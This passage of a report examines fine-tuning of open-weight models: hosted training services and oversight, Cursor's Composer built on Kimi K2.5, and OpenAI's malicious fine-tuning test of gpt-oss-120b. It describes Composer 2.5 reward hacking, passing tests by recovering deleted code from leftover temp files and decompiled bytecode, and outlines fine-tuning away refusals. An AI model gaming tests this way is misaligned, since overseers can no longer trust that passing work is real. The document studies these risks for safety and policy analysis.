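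For large models, using a service such as Tinker may be cheaper than renting chips. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained large open models with free software and concluded that Tinker was more cost-efficient. In their experiments, the chips that update the model spent 30 to 74% of the time waiting for rollouts. A service with many customers can probably fill much of that time with other customers' jobs.

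Customers depend on the provider's prices. In July 2026 Thinking Machines raised its charges for reading and writing by about 50% and for training by about 10%, citing the cost of computing, according to Beam's *Tinker model pricing* (2026). That raised the cost of the example run from about $265 to $344. The company announced price cuts in October, but in November it was still charging the July rates for Qwen3-8B.

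### Who keeps the trained model

Tinker trains with LoRA, so a run produces a small file of added parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* explains how customers can export this file for use elsewhere. The lab's *tinker_cookbook.weights* lists tools that merge the file with the base model and publish the result on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

The contract allows downloads less freely than the software does. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), the company "may permit" downloads and chooses which models qualify. Read literally, the clause covers only open models that existed in January 2026, when the company last updated the terms. That would exclude Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October. When the contract ends, customers normally have 30 days to collect their files, unless the company ended it because they broke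 it.

Downloading matters for safety because the provider can't monitor how a downloaded model is used. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted fine-tuning as a middle stage between a closed model and an open one. The provider keeps the weights on its servers, so it can monitor use, maintain safeguards and cut off access. This argument works for a model whose weights are still private, but not for most of the models on Tinker, because anyone can already download the base model and the customer can download what fine-tuning added.

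### Other services

Together AI divides the work in much the same way. The customer writes the training loop and owns the resulting model, while Together runs the infrastructure, according to Together AI's *Together Post-Training*. Fireworks, which Cursor used for Composer, is another competitor.

Prime Intellect charges by the GPU-hour, according to its *Models and pricing* page. *Models & Pricing*, apparently an earlier version of the page, lists prices per million tokens. With hourly billing, the customer pays for chips that sit idle while a slow tool responds, a cost the provider bears under token pricing.

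Prime Intellect also gives customers a wider choice of models. If a customer asks for an unlisted model, an ordinary run downloads it from Hugging Face and starts training. A customer could therefore start from a model whose refusals someone has already removed. Tinker's list is fixed, so its provider at least knows which model each customer started from.

OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning to developers in 2025. Customers supplied tasks and a grader, and OpenAI trained its o4-mini model on them. The finished model stayed on OpenAI's servers, and customers could use it only by sending requests there. This let OpenAI monitor how they used the model and switch it off long after training ended.

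### Rules and screening

Thinking Machines relies mostly on what customers declare about themselves. Customers must give accurate account details and may not hide their identity. They also confirm that they are not on US sanctions lists or similar foreign ones, that no sanctioned party owns half or more of them, and that they are not in an embargoed country. The terms do not mention identity documents or require customers to explain what a model is for.

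Tinker's rules ban illegal, fraudulent and violent uses, transmitting malicious code, and anything else that Thinking Machines Lab considers harmful. The company sets stricter rules for its own Inkling models in its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which specifically bans helping to create cyberweapons or weapons that could cause mass casualties, and removing a model's safeguards to do something the policy prohibits. Removing them for research appears to be allowed. Customers who train a Qwen or Kimi model have to follow that developer's licence instead of the Inkling policy, along with Tinker's general rules.

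Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to review customers' activity and content, by software or by hand, but isn't obliged to. It can immediately suspend the account of a customer who breaks the rules. Neither set of rules commits the company to screening training data or testing finished models. The terms make the customer responsible for fine-tuned models, and for the company's legal costs and losses if someone brings a claim over those models.

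OpenAI makes a firmer public commitment. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), which cover its products in general, it monitors use and may withdraw access from people who break or evade its rules.

### The service as a point of oversight

A training service can see much more than a company that only rents out chips, because every rollout passes through its servers as text, along with the signals that make some of the model's choices more likely. If a customer were rewarding a model for writing working attack code, the provider could in principle notice and refuse the job. The provider could also test whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests before the customer downloads it. That test could catch damage the customer didn't intend.

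However, the purpose is often unclear from the text. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the winning team in an American government contest for automated cyberdefence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Rollouts from an attacker's model could look much the same until the repair step. Safety researchers also remove a model's refusals to learn what it can do without them, as the company did with Inkling.

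Customers whom a provider turns away can move to rented or owned chips, which is easy for a small model but harder for a large one. Chen and colleagues used between 56 and 256 high-end chips for each experiment on models of at least 235 billion parameters. At October's price for the older H100, 256 chips cost about $700 an hour. The team also lost many runs to software failures, despite help from the tools' developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 12 times as many parameters as the Qwen model in those experiments. A provider's refusal therefore delays customers most when they want to train a very large model, and the largest models are generally the most capable.

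### Know-your-customer duties

Banks must check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious activity. Governments could place similar know-your-customer duties on training services. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a comparable rule that would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* describes a related idea, in which developers might one day give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users, for approved purposes.

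The best argument for such duties is that the same training job can be legitimate or dangerous depending on who orders it. A provider that knows its customers can let a hospital's security team train a model to find software flaws and refuse the same job to an anonymous account. Verified identities also make it harder for a banned customer to register again under another name. And if someone later uses a model in a crime, investigators have a record of who trained it.

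Cost is a serious objection to manual review for small jobs. New Tinker users receive $150 of free credit, enough for several small experiments according to Beam, and a review could cost more than the credit. Students and independent researchers would be affected most. Providers could limit the burden by checking only customers who train the largest models or spend above a set amount, although a spending threshold would miss cheap runs and encourage people to split their work among several accounts.

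The privacy risks depend on whether the provider checks identities or content. An identity check creates a store of personal documents and links named people to unpublished work, but nobody has to read their data. Checking what a customer is training means examining rollouts that may contain trade secrets or medical records. Thinking Machines promises never to train on customers' content and sells extra security controls to cautious industries. Some customers in those industries might leave if routine content inspection became compulsory.

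Both kinds of check are limited because customers can avoid them by training a small model on rented chips or using a provider in a country that doesn't require them. If a customer publishes a trained model, checks on that customer also don't cover the people who later use it.

These objections are strong against a general duty but much weaker against one that covers only the largest models. Someone training an 8-billion-parameter model has cheap alternatives, so a check would mostly burden honest customers. A customer training a model with trillions of parameters is already spending thousands of dollars and would find it hard to move elsewhere, so a check would add little to the bill and be more likely to stop a dangerous job. Its value would still depend on how many dangerous jobs providers receive, and providers are best placed to publish that figure.

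## Cursor's Composer, a coding agent built on an open Chinese model

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI agents. Its maker, the San Francisco start-up Anysphere, is usually called Cursor too. The company built its business on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, then began training its own coding models, called Composer. Composer 2 came out in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May. Cursor made both by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

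Cursor's method resembles the one the small teams used, but its training probably cost tens of millions of dollars. SpaceX, which also owns the AI lab behind the Grok models, bought Cursor in August.

### Choosing and extending the base model

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) names three open-weight models that Cursor considered as the base for Composer 2, all of them Chinese: Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The team tested how much the models knew about coding, how well they kept track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. The questions in the knowledge test came from moments when an earlier Composer had needed to look something up. The team chose Kimi K2.5 for its results on these tests and for how efficiently it runs. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

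Cursor then continued pre-training the model on a large collection of text, mostly code. Most of this training used sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended them to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long sessions. Cursor followed this with a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

An experiment on a smaller Qwen model supports doing continued pre-training before reinforcement learning. Cursor gave three copies of the model different amounts of continued pre-training, then the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code after pre-training, the higher its reward was after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps. Unlike small teams, which depend on the base model they download, Cursor could afford to improve its base model first.

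### Reinforcement in copies of the product

Cursor ran reinforcement learning in a recreation of its own product. Each rollout ran on a separate virtual computer with a software project and Composer's usual tools for reading and editing files, running commands, and searching the code or the web. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, never used the same task twice, and favoured harder tasks toward the end.

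The algorithm compares several rollouts of each task, as GRPO does, but Cursor chose not to divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts of a task pass the tests, but slight differences in style earn four of them a reward of 1.00 and the other four 0.98. With the division, the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the rollouts had failed. Without it, they are +0.01 and −0.01. This choice matters more for Composer than for an agent with a pass-or-fail reward, because Cursor also rewards communication and coding style.

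Cursor subtracts a penalty for long work from the reward:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The penalty keeps growing with $x$, but more and more slowly. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, for example, three units of work add 2 points to the penalty at the start of a task but only about 0.3 after 99 units. The penalty therefore pushes the model strongly to finish easy requests quickly, but only weakly to give up on hard ones.

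Long tasks can involve more text than the model can read at once. When that happens, Composer summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The final reward also applies to the summaries, so training discourages summaries that leave out important information.

All this takes far more infrastructure than a rented server with eight chips, but the infrastructure doesn't have to be in one data centre. The run used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Each of Cursor's clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual computers. Fireworks, the hosted training company, ran the model that produced the rollouts while Cursor's own chips updated the weights. After each step, Cursor sent out only the changes to the weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes even for a model with a trillion parameters.

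### What the training achieved

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares the finished model with its base and with the leading closed models of the time:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, before Cursor's training | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
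| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

SWE-bench Multilingual contains real software problems in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench contains tasks to complete in a computer terminal. CursorBench is Cursor's own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' work. A typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer.

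The largest gain, 25 points, is on Cursor's own benchmark, run in the same tools that Composer trained with. The finance agent's results had the same weakness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain depends on who tested the base model, Kimi K2.5. It would be less than one point measured against Moonshot's figure of 73.0%. Terminal-Bench gives the best outside evidence, because Composer 2 scores about 11 points higher than even Moonshot's figure for the base model.

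Cursor did not use SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which SERA and Nvidia's coding agent were evaluated. The benchmark's problems come from public projects, so their solutions can end up in training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that leading models could reproduce some memorized solutions. The benchmark is still informative for comparing an agent with its own base model, since the agent inherits whatever solutions the base model memorized, but it is less reliable for ranking agents with different base models.

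### Whether reinforcement taught new skills

Researchers compare two scores to check whether reinforcement learning did more than make a model reliable at what it could already do. The average score measures how often a single attempt succeeds, and the best-of-K score measures how often at least one of K attempts does. If training only makes the model produce solutions it could already produce more often, the average should rise while best-of-K stays roughly flat.

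Both rose during Composer 2's training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a short summary on Cursor's website, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems.

The result fits that reading but doesn't establish it. If training raises a model's chance of solving a task from 1% to 10%, its best-of-8 score rises from about 8% to 57%, even though the model could already solve the task occasionally. To show that a solution was new, Cursor would have to give the earlier model a very large number of attempts and find that it still failed. The result does suggest that a long run on varied tasks can make very rare successes common. Such successes have fewer chances to appear in a short run, like the mathematics agent's 40 steps.

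### Composer 2.5 and reward hacking

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, harder tasks and new methods. One of these methods targets individual mistakes, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, which hardly affects the final reward when it is one of hundreds of calls. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model, on that turn only, to match the changed probabilities without the hint.

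Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. To make one kind of task, Cursor has an agent delete a feature from a working program while keeping the rest running. Composer then has to rebuild the feature and receives a reward if the feature's original tests pass.

This led to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. In one case, Composer found a temporary file left behind by a Python tool, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct part of an outside software library. The tests pass whether the model worked out a feature itself or pieced it together from leftover files, so training reinforces both approaches.

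Cursor caught these cases with AI agents that monitor the training. It has published the two examples but no rate, so it is unclear how common the behaviour was or how much of it the monitoring missed. During Composer 2's training, the team had also seen the model writing long reasoning into code comments and using the terminal for everything. It added further rewards to discourage such habits. A small team that watches only the average reward would probably miss habits like these.

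The published tests give little information about safety. Besides CursorBench, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes tests of how the model handles vague requests, follows instructions, responds to interruptions and writes clean code, and whether it leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question. These tests measure how well Composer serves a developer and would not reveal whether Cursor's training had weakened Kimi K2.5's refusals.

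A single safety test would also go out of date quickly. According to its *Composer* page, Cursor has tried what it calls real-time reinforcement learning, in which it gives users new versions of the model, turns their reactions into rewards, and can release an improved version several times a day.

### Performance for the price

Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model came third on a coding-agent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a ranking that is better evidence than Cursor's own comparisons.

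Its main advantage is cost. In July 2026, Cursor listed these results on a newer and harder version of CursorBench:

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, highest setting | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, highest setting | 64.8% | $11.02 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, highest setting listed | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |

Composer 2.5 scored within two points of the best models Anthropic and OpenAI offered in May, at between an eighth and a twentieth of the cost. Two months after its release, it trailed Fable 5 by nearly 10 points. Its price is low partly because the base model uses only 32 billion parameters per token, and partly because Cursor chose to charge less for its own model.

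### Estimating the compute

When Composer 2 came out, a Cursor employee said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute behind it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the compute to the company's own training. The other 15% went into the base model, including both Kimi K2 and the training that turned it into Kimi K2.5.

These shares can be converted into totals because Moonshot has published how much text it used. It trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then made Kimi K2.5 by training on about 15 trillion more, a mixture of text and images. At $6N$ FLOP per token, the base model took about

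$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (30.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Dividing by the base model's share gives the totals. All the FLOP figures in this table are estimates.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's share | about 25% | 15% |
| Base model's compute | $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Compute that Cursor added | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
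| Total | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ |

If Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from Composer 2's weights, the $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ would include the earlier model's training. The announcement leaves this open.

The totals also depend on what Cursor meant by compute. If it meant operations, and nearly all of its training was reinforcement learning, Composer 2 would have needed about 69 trillion tokens of rollouts, more than twice as much text as Moonshot used for the base model. This estimate assumes $2N$ FLOP per token for generation and $6N$ for the update. Very long rollouts take more FLOP per token, which would lower the token count, but it is still high enough to suggest that Cursor may have compared chip time instead.

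Estimates based on chip time can greatly overstate the number of operations used in agent training. For the travel-planning agent, the two ways of counting differed by a factor of about seven. If Cursor's share were too high by the same factor, the total would be about $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Composer 2 and $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ for Composer 2.5. This correction is probably too large, since Cursor worked hard to keep its chips busy and used newer ones that perform more operations per hour. But the possible overestimate makes it uncertain whether Composer 2 used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk.

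### Tens of millions of dollars instead of hundreds

The cost is less sensitive to this problem, because companies pay for chip time whether or not the chips are busy. At 40% utilisation, the compute Cursor added to Composer 2 equals about 12 million H100 hours, or about $29 million at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour. The same calculation gives about $55 million for Composer 2.5. Cursor used Nvidia's newer B300 chips and faster, less precise arithmetic, so the real bills may have been lower.

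| Project | Compute added to the base model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics agent | $6.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP | $276 |
| SERA | $10^{21}$ FLOP | $2,000 |
| Composer 2 | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $29 million |
| Composer 2.5 | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $55 million |

Composer 2 therefore cost about 100,000 times as much to train as the mathematics agent. Both count as fine-tuning of an open-weight model, so the term is a poor guide to how much a developer has changed the model. The mathematics agent is a Qwen model with some extra training, whereas Cursor's own training accounted for most of the computing used to make Composer 2.

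The extra money paid for a model that works in many programming languages and on the vague requests that Cursor's users make. Composer also avoids SERA's trouble with unfamiliar tools because Cursor offers the model only in its own product, an approach few small teams could copy.

Much smaller customers can use part of Cursor's method. On Tinker, thousands of rollouts with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer and larger Moonshot model, cost about $18,500. But these customers would still lack Cursor's supply of realistic tasks and its millions of hours of chip time. Composer and the small projects are therefore each poor evidence of what training an open-weight model can achieve with the other's resources.

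### The undisclosed base model

Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. Within a day, a developer noticed that the model's internal name in Cursor's software included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model, and gave the estimate of about a quarter of the compute. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that the company should have named Kimi from the start. Cursor named Kimi in the technical report later that month, and in the announcement of Composer 2.5 on the day of that model's release.

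The omission raised a question about Moonshot's licence. Anyone may use and modify Kimi K2.5 commercially, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in its interface. Cursor had passed $1 billion in annual revenue by November 2025, or about $83 million a month, so the clause would ordinarily have applied.

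A Moonshot employee publicly questioned whether Cursor was respecting the licence. Cursor replied that it complied through its arrangement with Fireworks. Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. A company can agree on different terms with a particular customer, so Moonshot's statement probably settles the matter between the two companies, though the terms are private.

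Cursor's customers had a separate reason to want to know which model Composer came from. If researchers find a flaw in Kimi K2.5, or a prompt that gets around its safeguards, Composer may have the same problem, and customers who don't know its origin can't check for it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warns that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees began their inquiry in April and asked Anysphere for documents and briefings.

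This disclosure depended on a name that someone at Cursor had left visible. If the label had been chosen more carefully, outsiders would have had to infer the base model from its behaviour. Moonshot's attribution clause is also little help in tracing most derivatives, since nearly all small developers fall below its revenue limit.

### From start-up to part of SpaceX

Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, in April 2026, a month after releasing Composer 2. The deal let SpaceX either buy Cursor or pay $10 billion for the two companies to work together, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). SpaceX chose to buy Cursor in June, and Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the acquisition was complete. Cursor said access to SpaceX's chips would help it build stronger models that cost less to run.

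The two companies had already begun to combine their models. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as "trained alongside Cursor", and Grok 4.6 followed two days before the acquisition closed. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the Cursor product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. Composer belonged to a major lab by the end of 2026, so Composer 2, which Cursor released before the partnership began, is the clearer example of work done outside one.

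The need for computing power is one likely reason for the sale. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute in total. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's estimated total, the new model would need about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which would cost over $600 million at the same H100 price. An open-weight base had let Cursor compete without spending that much, but the company evidently did not expect to keep up that way. The $60 billion price may also have been reason enough for its owners to sell.

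Cursor was also vulnerable because it sold access to models from companies whose coding agents competed with its own. Two weeks after SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). OpenAI first set the cutoff for 12 November and later extended it without a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Anthropic's and Google's models are still available in the product.

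Nobody can cut off a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.5 in this way, but using it carries a political risk. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the House committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. As part of SpaceX, Anysphere can replace them with Grok. This would have been much harder for an independent Cursor, since all three base models it named as candidates for Composer 2 were Chinese.

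## OpenAI's test of how dangerous its open model could be made

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. Because OpenAI could not withdraw the models once they were out, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one before the release to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a well-equipped attacker could gain from it.

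Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call the method malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of risk when an attacker can retrain the model.

The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training it took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). If the chips ran at 40% utilisation, that is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 30% of the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. OpenAI tested the model for catastrophic misuse even though it was below that threshold.

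### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialist data and can spend at least $1 million on chip time. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 an hour, $1 million would rent about 590,000 H100-hours, over a quarter of what OpenAI used to train the model.

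OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. Its scores on general tests stayed about the same. The researchers then trained it separately for biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on a mixture of public and internal questions and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, the model practised in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security competition puzzles where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

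OpenAI used the same kind of agentic training that small teams use, but with its own software and data. It kept the altered weights private and published only an outline of the method.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3, from earlier in 2025. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, so if the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should be below High too. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

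### Biology scores

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives results on four biology tests. The table shows the percentage scores and the expert baselines OpenAI used.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Best other open model | o3 without refusals | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
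| Long written answers about biological threats | 0 (refused) | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek) | 39.2 | 54 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The altered model roughly matched o3 on the first two tests. On hands-on knowledge, it is one point ahead of o3 in the study's text but 1.2 points behind in the plotted scores. o3 kept a clear lead at finding errors in lab procedures, though no model reached the expert baseline on that task. The evidence that gpt-oss stayed below o3 therefore comes mostly from these error-finding tests.

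SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with less reassuring results. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio also tested the models by hand and, according to OpenAI, found o3 more reliable and thorough. The conclusion that gpt-oss remained below o3 still holds, but the margin in biology was small.

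Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. The extra biology training added another 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the test. An attacker without OpenAI's specialist data might therefore have produced a model almost as capable.

### Hacking scores

Training the model to hack helped even less. The altered model scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of them without help.

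Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mainly because it misjudged time limits, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. The model had already had extensive agent training before its release, so further training on 264 hacking challenges improved it little. Training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions did not help much either.

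An attacker can also try again after a failure. The team estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but they would probably attract attention on a live system.

The base model mattered more than the extra training, as it did in the small teams' projects. The results of this kind of test therefore become outdated quickly, because an attacker who gains little from retraining gpt-oss can wait for someone to release a stronger model.

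### The rule for releasing the model

OpenAI based its decision on whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in hazardous biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance open models in hazardous biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b.

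The reasoning can be written as a pair of conditions:

$$c < H \quad \text{and} \quad c \le b + \delta$$

Here $c$ is the capability of the altered model, $H$ is the High threshold, $b$ is the capability of the best open model already available, and $\delta$ is the largest increase that counts as insignificant. OpenAI did not use a formula and has not published values for $H$ or $\delta$.

The condition involving $b$ concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. The argument for it is that if an attacker can download Kimi K2 today, withholding an equally capable model protects nobody and denies the public its benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favors marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, because a threshold should reflect the harm that AI adds.

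In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this the right rule for a company that has decided to release open models, provided that different answers would really have stopped the release. But he doubted that the increase was as small as OpenAI suggested. He also pointed out that gpt-oss is much cheaper and easier to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out ease of use.

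The comparison is more cautious because it probably overstates gpt-oss's contribution. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, and it tested those without web browsing. They would probably have scored higher with the same treatment.

### How small steps add up

OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they were released during testing. Within a few weeks, these releases from other companies made the altered gpt-oss look much less significant. On the test of hands-on knowledge, it was 7 points ahead of DeepSeek but only 1 point ahead of Kimi K2.

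This can repeat indefinitely. If developers treat any increase of up to 3 points as insignificant, ten releases that each add 3 points would raise the best open model by 30 points, and every developer could truthfully say that its own release added little. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

Other researchers have criticised the marginal-risk approach on these grounds:

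- *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that open-weight releases must not depend on comparison with earlier ones, and calls that practice a slippery slope.
- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that acceptable-looking increases can compound into a substantial total.
- *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies do not share a common baseline, so total risk could rise without anyone detecting it.

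The problem also affects closed models. Google DeepMind's safety framework also lets the company justify deployment by comparing the added risk with that of its competitors, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies count models they only expect rivals to release, each could behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

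A release can also help rivals build their next models. Mowshowitz considered this the main downside of releasing gpt-oss, because anyone can read the model's reasoning and use it as training data. Ai2 used other open models' reasoning this way to train SERA. A comparison made on release day leaves out this effect on later models.

The fixed threshold $H$ is meant to stop the climb, but it can do so only if it is not moved and other developers respect a similar limit. Once one company has released an open model above $H$, the marginal argument favours letting others match it, while the threshold rules this out. OpenAI did not have to resolve this conflict, because by its own assessment every model in the comparison was below High or no stronger than gpt-oss.

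Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable measure of what one release changes, but a poor basis for an industry-wide policy. A regulator could instead measure every release against a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on a particular date or what people can do without AI.

### Outside reviewers and OpenAI's replies

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

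Some of these changes affected the evidence directly. METR (2025) had focused on the test of errors in published lab procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. An earlier version of this test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss more practice at similar problems and added the test with unpublished procedures, whose answers a model cannot find online.

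OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations:

- A reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain.
- Another proposal was to drop the published-procedures test, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, since removing it would have left a gap.
- Reviewers also suggested measuring how much an open model could help with questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

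The most important disagreement was about the High threshold. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement based on test results, likely attackers and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds before testing, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

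Outsiders therefore cannot check the central finding. They can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, but not how far either model was below the High threshold. OpenAI designed the tests, set the threshold, judged the result and stood to gain from the release.

The review was too narrow to make up for this. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed, at OpenAI's request, one reference to an unpublished draft, but says it left its conclusions unchanged.

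Still, OpenAI disclosed more than most developers of open models at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, seeking advice and publishing which recommendations it had rejected. He also noted that OpenAI had once promised to test all its leading models this rigorously, then dropped the promise. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the release was beneficial overall but saw about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would, in hindsight, count as High in biology.

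### What the test could miss

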